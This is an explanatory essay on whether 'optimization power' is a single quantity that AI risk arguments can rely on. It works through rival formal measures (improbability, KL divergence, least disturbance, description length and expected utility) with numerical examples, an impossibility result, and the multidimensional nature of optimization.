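# Whether optimization power is a single quantity that AI risk arguments can rely on

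## What is "optimization power", and what would it take for it to be one quantity?

Optimization power is the supposed amount by which a process pushes outcomes toward a goal. The phrase comes from writing on AI risk, where people apply it to things as different as a chess program, a car company and natural selection. Many of their arguments rely on the claim that a system that optimizes a little is useful and one that optimizes a great deal is dangerous. This assumes that both amounts lie on a single scale, which is not obvious. Mass is a single quantity, so any two objects can be compared by it. Athletic ability also comes in degrees, but it covers speed, strength and endurance, and there is no fixed rate of exchange between them.

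### Predicting the result without the moves

The idea of optimization power starts from the observation that we can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move, since anyone who reliably could would play as well as Kasparov, but can still bet with confidence that Kasparov will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose 2008 blog posts gave optimization power its usual meaning, used this example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), along with one about a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up, and would know it just as well if the friend lived across town and took different streets.

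For most physical processes, predicting the outcome requires following the steps that lead to it. LessWrong's reference entry *Optimization* compares the chess engine Stockfish with a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. Assuming that Stockfish heads for checkmate correctly predicts how its game will end. But the ball doesn't avoid pits to reach the bottom, so to find out where it stops, one has to follow it from slope to slope until it gets stuck in a pit.

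In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, readers asked whether gravity is an optimizer too, since a pinball's path can't be calculated but the ball still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader answered that water under gravity never runs uphill a little so that it can run downhill a lot later. A chess player makes that kind of trade whenever he gives up a piece to win the game.

### The improbability measure

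Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) turned the idea into a number, and his *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) went through the details six weeks later. The recipe is short. List the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by the goal in question. Count those at least as good as the outcome that did happen, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance:

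optimization power in bits = −log₂ (probability of doing at least this well without the optimizer)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such formulas, gives a simple example. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well at random is 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the chance of doing as well at random, so a result that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits.

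The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Randomly shuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, and most products of design are similarly improbable.

The recipe needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better. Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) uses the example A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where ~ marks indifference. If all five outcomes are equally likely, a process that brings about D scores 1.3 bits, because two of the five, D and E, are at least as good as D. A process that brings about B scores 0.3 bits.

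The other input is a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer were absent or took some default action. The example with eight outcomes used a uniform baseline. If the best two would have come about half the time anyway, achieving the second best counts as 1 bit instead of 2, even though the process and the result are the same. Yudkowsky noticed that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee could hardly find, because they tacitly measure from a baseline that already includes a human mind. He thought this was one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress.

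The formula does not include effort. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's post had already suggested measuring intelligence separately, as optimization power divided by the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid, because it needed a planet and billions of years, even though people still cannot build a butterfly. He did not expect anyone to compute exact figures outside small formal problems, and offered the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

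### Utilities, divergences and proxies

A preference ordering is enough for the improbability measure, but choosing among gambles requires a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the gaps between them are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the three values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

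The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Adding 7 to every number, or doubling them all, never changes which act is best, so one person's utility of 10 has no fixed relation to another's.

The improbability measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. If three outcomes are equally likely, it gives the second best 0.6 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect, and it is one reason for the rival formulas.

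Some of those rivals use KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. Replacing a fair coin with one that always lands heads gives a divergence of 1 bit, and replacing it with one that lands heads 90% of the time gives about half a bit. Coins equally biased toward tails would give the same figures, because KL divergence measures change in any direction, whether or not anyone wants it.

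A proxy is the objective that a system actually optimizes, which is an imperfect substitute for what people want. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings of its answers, the ratings are a proxy for how good the answers are. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

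*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, which makes four possible settings. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The agent's proxy for those values matches them exactly on the first three settings but gives the crash 1.0, so an agent that maximizes the proxy will crash the trains.

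### Four things "one quantity" could mean

Writers on AI risk seldom state how strong a claim they are making when they treat optimization power as a quantity. Measurement theory has terms for the options. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. A ratio scale allows only multiplying by a positive constant.

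The weakest claim is that any two systems can be ranked. The Mohs scale ranks mineral hardness from 1 to 10 by which mineral scratches which, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Athletic ability can't be ranked even this way until somebody decides how to weigh the events, because a sprinter beats a marathon runner over 100 metres and loses over 42 kilometres. The decathlon ranks athletes using a points table, but officials could have drawn up a different one. Optimizers may be in the same position. A chess engine that beats every human at chess cannot plan a dinner, so its rank relative to a person depends on which tasks count and for how much. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he declined to equate intelligence with bits scored in an arbitrary domain.

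A stronger claim is that differences in optimization power can be compared, so that one could say a new model gained as much over its predecessor as the predecessor had over the model before. Temperature in Celsius allows this, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. It does not support ratios, and 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is a convention. Unlike Celsius, a score in bits has a natural zero once somebody has fixed the baseline and the ordering, and each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck. But equal differences in bits need not be equal differences in benefit, harm or difficulty, which are what people usually want to compare.

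Some quantities can also be added by physically combining objects. Two one-kilogram weights in the same pan balance a two-kilogram weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how early theorists took this kind of combining as the hallmark of measurement. Temperatures don't add this way, since mixing two cups of water at 30 degrees gives water at 30 degrees. Stevens thought the theorists had made too much of addition, and he argued that one could construct even a scale of weight without ever placing two weights in one pan.

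Whether bits of optimization add depends on how the goals combine. Suppose a process faces two separate problems, each with eight equally likely outcomes, and gets the second best on both. It scores 2 bits on each problem. If "at least as good" means at least as good on each problem, 4 of the 64 combinations qualify and the joint score is 4 bits, the sum of the separate scores. If combinations are instead judged by the sum of their two ranks, a better result on one problem can make up for a worse result on the other. First place on either problem with third place on the other then also qualifies, which brings the total to 6 combinations and lowers the score to 3.4 bits.

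The most demanding claim is that one unit works for all systems and goals, as the kilogram works for both flour and iron. Temperature passes this test even though it failed the test of addition, so meeting the most demanding of the four claims doesn't guarantee meeting the others. People in this field are drawn to the precedent of information, which was a vague notion until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication made it possible to measure a telegram and a photograph in the same bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises the question of whether something similar could be true of optimization. A follow-up three months later, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), reported negative evidence.

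Expressing every score in bits doesn't show that optimization power is one quantity. A one-in-a-million chess result and a one-in-a-million car design both score 19.9 bits, but each score depends on its own baseline and ranking. Similarly, a chess player and a swimmer can both be in the top 1% of their fields without having the same amount of any shared ability.

### Where risk arguments use the quantity

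Optimization power is most familiar from the claim that strong optimization is dangerous. Cross and colleagues state this claim mathematically, using a single number k, zero or greater, for an agent's "optimizing power". At k = 0 the agent leaves the probabilities of the world's states unchanged. As k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. One version multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to the power of k times the agent's value for that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the railway junction example, with the four settings equally likely at the start, the expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, about 0.49 at k = 1 and about 0.26 at k = 10, and it approaches zero as k increases further.

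Other papers use the quantity to argue that weaker optimization is safer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a parameter for "optimization pressure" and a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With a suitable proxy and tight enough limits on its capabilities, the agent improves on the present state of affairs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody can predict the point at which a proxy breaks down.

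The quantity also appears in claims that optimization has limits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose position is unknown and which decides whether the world survives. Forcing it to the safe setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit of entropy must go elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Such reasoning could in principle establish a limit on what any machine can achieve, provided that the bits of physical entropy are the same bits used to measure the machine's power over the things people care about.

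## Do the proposed formulas give the same answer in the same case?

The proposed formulas give different answers in the same case, and sometimes they differ on which of two actions is the stronger optimization. Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely if nobody acts, with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20, which average 5.125. Action A guarantees the second-best outcome (6). Action B gives a 50% chance of the best outcome (20) and a 50% chance of the worst (0). A's expected utility is 6 and B's is 10.

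### Ranks, probabilities and nudges

The improbability measure scores single outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends it to actions by averaging the scores of the outcomes an action might produce. A's outcome is in the top two of eight, which gives 2 bits. B's best outcome scores 3 bits and its worst scores 0, for an average of 1.5, so A is the stronger optimization on this measure.

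The measure uses only the ranking, so these scores would stay the same whether the best outcome were worth 7 or a million. B would be no better than doing nothing if it were worth 7, and hardly anyone would choose A if it were worth a million.

Doing nothing also gets a positive score. A random draw from the baseline averages 1.09 bits on the improbability measure, since it usually beats the worst outcome. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), by the researcher Alex Altair, introduces "counterfactual optimization" for systems that move up or down a ranking by default. Subtracting the default score of 1.09 bits leaves 0.91 bits for A and 0.41 for B, so A still scores higher.

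KL divergence from the baseline also ranks A above B, but for a different reason. A moves all the probability onto an outcome that had a one-in-eight chance, which is 3 bits of change. B splits the probability equally between two such outcomes, which is 2 bits. An action that guaranteed the worst outcome would also score 3 bits.

Scott Garrabrant suggested the least-disturbance measure, and *Optimisation Measures* worked it out. The score is the KL divergence between the baseline and the closest probability distribution whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's. For A, whose expected utility is 6, that distribution raises the chance of the best outcome from 12.5% to about 17%, mostly by making the worst outcomes less likely. For B, whose expected utility is 10, it raises the chance to about 40%. The scores are 0.015 bits for A and 0.36 bits for B, so the ranking reverses.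 Almost all of A's 3 bits of change were what *Optimisation Measures* calls "wasted motion", because a slight change to the probabilities would have achieved the same expected utility.

These figures average the logarithms using the new probabilities, which is the usual way to measure a move away from a baseline. The formula in *Optimisation Measures* swaps the two distributions and averages using the old probabilities, which gives 0.013 bits for A and 0.28 for B. An action that makes the best outcome certain scores 3 bits with the usual formula and infinity with the swapped one, because the swapped divergence is infinite whenever an outcome that was possible under the baseline becomes impossible.

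### Formulas that depend on how one writes the utilities

John Wentworth's proposal in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) is based on coding theory. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages, which is why Morse code has one dot for E and four symbols for Q. Wentworth imagines a code that gives the shortest strings to the outcomes an optimizer prefers. Optimizing then means making the world shorter to describe in that code. If the code gives short strings to worlds with a house in them, a builder who turns lumber into a house shortens the world's description.

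Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a code by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. An outcome's description length is then minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. In the example, the worst outcome takes 20 bits to describe, the second best takes 14, and the best takes almost none. The average length is 14.875 bits under the baseline, 14 under A and 10 under B, so A shortens the baseline average by 0.875 bits and B shortens it by 4.875.

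*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that those savings equal the gains in expected utility. Doubling every utility leaves preferences unchanged but raises the savings to 1.75 and 9.75 bits. Wentworth had noted that a family of codes fits any one utility function, and was mainly looking for better mathematical foundations for the idea of an agent. One reader suggested that the scale of the utilities might be meaningful. Real systems may pick better options more often instead of always picking the best, and the scale would then show how big a difference has to be before the system responds to it. One of the post's authors agreed this was possible, but asked where the scale would come from.

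*Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), an earlier proposal by Altair, defines optimization power as the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility, so it works like an interest rate. Altair required the measure to be positive when expected utility was rising and negative when it was falling. Altair also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, reasoning that optimizers naturally improve themselves and so get better and better returns.

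To apply this to a single action, *Optimisation Measures* divides the gain by the baseline's expected utility. A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.95. If we add 10 to every utility, which again changes no preference, the scores fall to 0.058 and 0.32. If we subtract 5 instead, they rise to 7 and 39. Altair recognized the problem and suggested that utility might have a true zero, at the point where an optimizer has no resources and can't do anything. One commenter thought none of this was necessary and proposed using the plain rate of change of expected utility.

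A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which gives 0.15 for A and 0.82 for B. Rescaling utility or adding a constant to it doesn't change these values, but they are still expected utility in another unit.

The post tries to bring utility into the improbability measure with a formula that counts utility upward from the worst outcome. The formula takes the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that share to bits. A scores 0.66 bits and B 0.52. Adding a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening under the baseline or either action raises A's score to 1.99 bits and B's to 1.49, close to the original improbability scores. The post rejects the formula because of this sensitivity, but mistakenly describes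 the effect as a fall toward zero.

| Measure | Action A | Action B | Higher score | What can change the score without changing any preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6 | 10 | B | Rescaling utilities or adding a constant |
| Improbability | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | A | Neither of these |
| KL divergence from baseline | 3 bits | 2 bits | A | Neither of these |
| Least disturbance | 0.015 bits | 0.36 bits | B | Neither of these |
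| Description length saved | 0.875 bits | 4.875 bits | B | Rescaling utilities |
| Altair's 2012 proposal | 0.17 | 0.95 | B | Adding a constant |
| Utility above the worst outcome | 0.66 bits | 0.52 bits | A | Listing a terrible outcome that cannot happen |

The measures that put B ahead all depend on an action only through its expected utility, so they necessarily give the same order, but the margins differ. B's gain in expected utility and its saving in description length are both 5.6 times A's, while its least-disturbance score is about 25 times A's. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so small gains get very low scores.

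### What would have happened otherwise

The baseline in the example was an assumption. Altair wrote in 2012 that, for real systems, the phrase "in the absence of" an optimizer is much more complicated than it sounds. It could mean that the matter making up the optimizer is gone, or that it is there but inactive. We can at least imagine an AI in a box doing nothing, but it is harder to say what evolution or a forest fire would be like if it did nothing.

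A commenter proposed replacing the system's output with random noise. Altair answered that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls will jerk around and hit things, while a car with no driver stays put. A driver who gets home without a collision has therefore achieved a lot compared with random steering, but a parked car would have avoided the same collisions.

The baseline also depends on the observer's beliefs. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one of its authors described a robot that tidies a room. An observer who thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot would give the robot 11 bits, while one who thinks the chance was 1 in 4,096 would give it 12. Several readers found it strange that a quantity meant to describe the robot should depend on what the observer believes. The author replied that one could instead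 run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. That experiment is possible for a room but not for a national economy or the history of life.

### Hard to find or good to have

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the improbability measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He wrote that an AI "is not one to fear" if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

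Some readers defended the measure, correctly pointing out that this limit comes from the problem. If half of all possible solutions achieve at least 99% of the available value, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can't add much. But someone worried about an AI wants to know how much difference it could make, and Armstrong's example shows that they can't work that out from the number of bits.

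The measure isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. One commenter compared two puzzles. In the first, a program has to find the number that gives a required sum when added to another number. In the second, it has to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. The puzzles can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either. A pocket calculator solving the first then scores as many bits as an extraordinarily powerful machine solving the second.

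A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing them gets vastly different scores.

Armstrong defended the measure against the complaint that it ignores limited resources. The score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available, and not to an algorithm alone. An AI that has a year to produce something and spends it on an exhaustive search that would take far longer achieves nothing and scores zero. The same brain or program can therefore score high in one setting and low in another. This is reasonable if the score measures what a system accomplished, but awkward if it is meant to measure what the system could do elsewhere. Two years later, in a comment on *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014),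 which looked for a formal definition and did not find one, Armstrong called optimization power a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

### One moment or a whole path

The scores so far have each been for a single final outcome, but most processes that people worry about go on for years, so someone has to choose when to measure. Suppose the same eight outcomes are now states the world could be in each year. Over five years, a steady process produces a utility of 4 every year, while an erratic one produces 0, 1, 6, 20 and 3. The steady process has the higher utility at the end of the fifth year, 4 to 3, although the erratic one was ahead a year earlier, 20 to 4.

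One can wait for a process to settle down and then measure it, but this requires a rule for deciding when it has settled, and many processes never settle.

Another approach is to combine the years. With only a ranking one can't take an average, because ranks aren't amounts, but one can compare the processes by their worst, median or best year. The steady process wins on the worst and median years, and the erratic one wins on the best. Which year matters depends on the task. Somebody searching for a proof needs to succeed only once, while the operators of a nuclear reactor care a great deal about their worst day. One could also require that no year be worse than the one before, but this would disqualify a chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate.

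If we convert the ranks to numbers so that we can average them, which process scores higher depends on the conversion. If we number the states from 1 to 8, the steady process averages 5 and the erratic one 4.4. If we use improbability scores, the steady process averages 1 bit a year and the erratic one 1.17. If we use the original utilities, the steady process averages 4 and the erratic one 6. To compute a total, we must also decide how much later years count compared with earlier ones. These choices turn the ranking of states into a reward function summed over time, and whoever does the measuring has supplied much of that function.

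### Whether an optimizer needs utilities

A ranking isn't enough to choose between A and B, for the same reason that it wasn't enough to decide whether to carry the umbrella. The improbability measure does score A and B, but only by treating its bits as utilities, with the worst outcome worth 0, the second best 2 and the best 3. Those numbers come from the baseline and may have nothing to do with what the optimizer prefers.

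For cases where the utility function is known, Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based on how improbable it would be for a random plan to have such a high expected utility. This reverses the ranking of A and B, but it requires someone to specify which plans were possible. Suppose there are nine equally likely plans, consisting of B and one plan that guarantees each of the eight outcomes. Two of them do at least as well as B and three do at least as well as A, so B scores 2.17 bits and A scores 1.58. If we also allow a coin flip between any two of the outcomes, there are 36 plans. B still scores 2.17 bits, but A's score rises to 2 bits even though A hasn't changed.

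Altair's 2012 proposal used expected utility partly because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. By 2023, Altair no longer thought optimization had anything to do with utility functions. *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) uses only an ordering, which ranks states without measuring the differences between them. Dovetail, Altair's research group, similarly defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states.

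In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argued that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. According to Altair, gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, never faces such a choice. It just moves in whichever direction lowers a number. Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles either, since it only generates mutations, some of which die out.

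If this is right, it is much less of a defect that the improbability measure doesn't reflect the size of differences, as one of the post's authors acknowledged. The other author was less sure that orderings were enough, and suggested that it might make sense to give holes weights if a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large one twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. Altair replied that the theory so far covered only deterministic systems, where there is just one path and so nothing happens "twice as often".

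The distinction works well for a deterministic system that heads toward some states and away from others. Gradient descent is a less convincing example. Engineers train a neural network by reducing its average error over many examples, and that average depends on the size of each error. If they changed the error scores but kept their ranking, training could produce a different network, such as one that makes many small mistakes instead of a few big ones.

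The distinction also doesn't make a ranking alone sufficient for most arguments about AI risk. These arguments are usually about agents that act under uncertainty, and by Altair's own account such agents need utilities to decide what to do. For them, whether A or B is the stronger optimization depends on how much better the best outcome is than the second best.

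## Can any single formula have all the properties wanted of it?

*Optimisation Measures* lists six formal requirements for a measure of optimization and shows that only expected utility, with a suitable choice of zero and unit, satisfies them all. Its authors had hoped for something more informative than expected utility, so they counted the result as evidence against their approach.

### The six requirements

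Let p be the baseline distribution, a the distribution of outcomes that some action produces, and u the utility function. Let E(p) and E(a) be the expected utilities under p and a. A measure is then a formula, OP(p, a, u), that turns these inputs into a score. It should have the following properties:

1. Continuity: a tiny change in p, a or u changes the score only slightly.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, a, αu) = OP(p, a, u) for any α > 0.
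3. Invariance under translation: OP(p, a, u + β) = OP(p, a, u) for any β.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, a, u) = 0 whenever E(a) = E(p).
5. Strict monotonicity: OP(p, a, u) > OP(p, b, u) whenever E(a) > E(b).
6. Linearity in probabilities: OP(p, λa + (1 − λ)b, u) = λOP(p, a, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, b, u) for any λ from 0 to 1.

The two invariance requirements are there because a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Together, the zero requirement and monotonicity make gains in expected utility count as positive and losses as negative. Linearity comes from an analogy with Shannon's theory, where each message carries some amount of information and the entropy of a source is the average over its messages. If optimization works the same way, each outcome has its own score, and an action's score is the average over the outcomes it might produce.

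None of the proposed formulas has all six properties. The improbability measure isn't continuous. In the example with eight outcomes, the second best has a utility of 6 and scores 2 bits. If we gradually raise the third best's utility from 5 to 6, the second best's score stays at 2 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops abruptly to 1.4. The measure also fails the zero requirement, because doing nothing gets a positive score. It fails monotonicity because action A (a guaranteed 6) scores higher than action B (a coin flip between 20 and 0). Wentworth's description-length formula fails the scaling requirement, Altair's 2012 proposal fails translation, and the least-disturbance measure fails linearity.

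### Why only expected utility is left

The proof first uses linearity. Since any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of certainties, an action's score is the average of the scores, v, for bringing about each outcome with certainty. The two invariance requirements then imply that v depends only on the preferences, not on which utility function represents them.

But v assigns a number to each outcome, so v is itself a utility function. By monotonicity, it ranks actions in the same order as u does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on choice among gambles implies that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit. So v is just u with a new zero and a new unit. The zero requirement puts the new zero at the baseline's expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose:

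OP(p, a, u) = (E(a) − E(p)) / s

Here s is a positive number that can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. It must double when all the utilities double.

The theorem needs one exception that the post doesn't mention, for a utility function that values all outcomes equally. The scaling requirement means that multiplying the utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers never changes the score. In the limit, though, every utility is zero and the score must be zero too, so a formula that gives a nonzero score before the limit can't be continuous there.

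Every formula that satisfies the requirements therefore gives B 5.6 times A's score, which is the ratio of their gains in expected utility. Within a single decision, the measure adds no information beyond expected utility. People want a common quantity so they can compare decisions with different goals or baselines, but those comparisons depend on s, which the requirements do not determine.

One possible unit the post suggests is the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. If those outcomes have equal utility, the formula divides by zero, and the post suggests reading the result as zero or infinity. The post does not mention that the unit is negative if someone prefers the second outcome to the first, which gives every improvement a negative score.

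Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes avoids both problems. The gap in the example is 20, so A scores 0.044 and B scores 0.24. But adding the impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 lowers the scores to 0.0009 and 0.0048. Impossible outcomes don't affect the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. However, the standard deviation is zero whenever the baseline makes one outcome certain, and then no improvement on that outcome has a finite score.

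The post's seventh requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if, for example, an impossible outcome distorts it. An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, as information does for probability, whereas an odds ratio just expresses probabilities in another form.

This requirement is informal, so the theorem doesn't prove that a good measure is impossible, despite the word "Impossibility" in the post's title. The post calls the theorem "moderately strong evidence" and allows that some subtler choice of s might be interesting. That seems unlikely to help within a single decision, where s can't change the order of the actions or the ratios between their scores. The post also considers the possibility that there is nothing to find, because utility functions already measure optimization directly.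 Its authors had no plans to continue, and one of them moved on to a related quantity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how goal-directed a system is.

### Giving up linearity

Dropping linearity allows measures such as the least-disturbance measure. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. Guaranteeing the good one scores 1 bit and doing nothing scores 0. Flipping a fair coin to decide between these two actions gives the good outcome a 75% chance. Linearity would require half a bit, but the least-disturbance measure gives 0.19 bits.

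However, the least-disturbance measure doesn't score single outcomes. Yudkowsky's idea began with an observed result, such as a car arriving at the airport, but applying this measure also requires knowing how likely the driver was to end up everywhere else. In the analogy with Shannon, this is like having entropy without having information. As a possible compromise, the post mentions requiring only that a mixture score no more than the average of its parts. The least-disturbance measure meets this weaker condition for actions that improve on the baseline.

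Garrabrant's original suggestion gives zero to every action that lowers expected utility. This violates monotonicity, so the post adds negative scores for losses. For accidental damage, it uses the smallest change that would restore expected utility to its starting level. For deliberate harm, it suggests using the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as much harm. These amounts generally differ, so the score for a loss depends on whether anybody intended it.

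### Difficulty or desirability

A commenter on the post questioned the zero requirement and monotonicity. Someone who wants to maximize income could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so it scores higher under monotonicity, but it isn't obvious that robbery takes less optimization.

The reply conceded that it would be reasonable to measure how hard an outcome is to achieve instead of how desirable it is, but argued that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. If a bank robber neither enjoys the work nor makes much money from it, the robbery isn't very impressive, however hard it was. The reply added, as an afterthought, that the value of what people achieve is some evidence of how many options they had, while difficulty isn't, because people don't usually aim for what is difficult.

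According to the afterthought, achieved utility is a clue to someone's abilities but not a measure of them. For example, an heir with a large income has many options but may have no skill.

Measuring difficulty would need different information. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that picking up a nearby water bottle is trivial, while producing one from a uniform soup of matter is vastly harder, even though the result and its value are the same. We could adjust the baseline to make the bottle less probable wherever it is harder to get, but to set those probabilities we would already have to know what is hard to get and where, which is most of what we wanted to measure.

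### Several dimensions

People mean at least five things by strong optimization: how small a target the system hits, how much utility it gains, how well it withstands disturbances, how many different goals it can serve, and how few resources it uses. A system can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, it can reach an outcome that is difficult to achieve but not desirable.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats robustness as central. It defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A system is more robust if it can withstand larger disturbances and more kinds of them. The improbability measure doesn't capture this. It can give the same score to a shell and a heat-seeking missile that hit the same ship, though only the missile would still have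 hit if the ship had turned. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay, also takes robustness as the most promising basis for a theory of optimization, but rejects Flint's definition as too lenient because it includes a ball rolling downhill.

Robustness isn't a single scale either, because a change can make a system more robust to one kind of disturbance and less robust to another. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if someone nudges it. Adding a robot instructed to get the ball there lets the system overcome barriers too, which Flint counts as stronger optimization. But Flint also notes that flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill, a weakness the ball alone didn't have.

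Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) emphasizes the range of tasks an agent can handle. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

*Robust Constraint* points out that the concept of optimization power also assumes a single notion of resources, but there is no fixed exchange rate between time, energy and computation. One comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished the total number of trials from the number that have to happen one after another. Natural selection can test billions of bacteria at once, but each generation has to wait for the one before.

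The following table compares three systems on all five dimensions.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess engine | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallness of target | A band of a few degrees | Winning lines of play against a strong opponent | Organisms that survive and reproduce, a minute share of the ways to arrange their atoms |
| Gain in utility | A comfortable room | A won game | Unclear, since no utility function comes with it |
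| Robustness | Recovers from an open window but not from a broken sensor | Handles any legal move but not a change of rules | Has continued through mass extinctions |
| Range of goals | One temperature at a time | One game | Many ways of living, but all of them serve reproduction |
| Resources | A sensor, a switch and some fuel | A computer and a few minutes | A planet and billions of years |

Natural selection hits the smallest targets and uses by far the most resources. The thermostat has the easiest target and uses the fewest resources. The thermostat and the chess engine can't be ranked on robustness because they face different disturbances.

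Natural selection may not even have a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Optimization* describes a case in which one gene variant beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A population cycling through these variants isn't moving up any ranking, so Yudkowsky concluded that we can't interpret it as optimizing.

### When one system clearly optimizes more

If optimization has several dimensions, one system clearly optimizes more than another only when it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A new version of a chess engine meets this condition if it beats the old one on the same computer and is otherwise no worse, but not if it needs ten times the computing power. Kasparov and Deep Blue can't be ranked this way, because Deep Blue won the match but Kasparov could do a wider range of tasks.

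Power raises a similar problem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers all the options of another and more, it clearly gives more power, and an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely to choose it. But Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every pair of positions can predict such an agent's choices in this way.

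The proof uses two positions that suit different agents. There are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. The first position is better for an agent that dislikes only one outcome, because it can avoid that outcome for certain rather than five times in six. The second is better for an agent that likes only one outcome, because it can get that outcome half the time rather than a third of the time. We therefore can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the goals.

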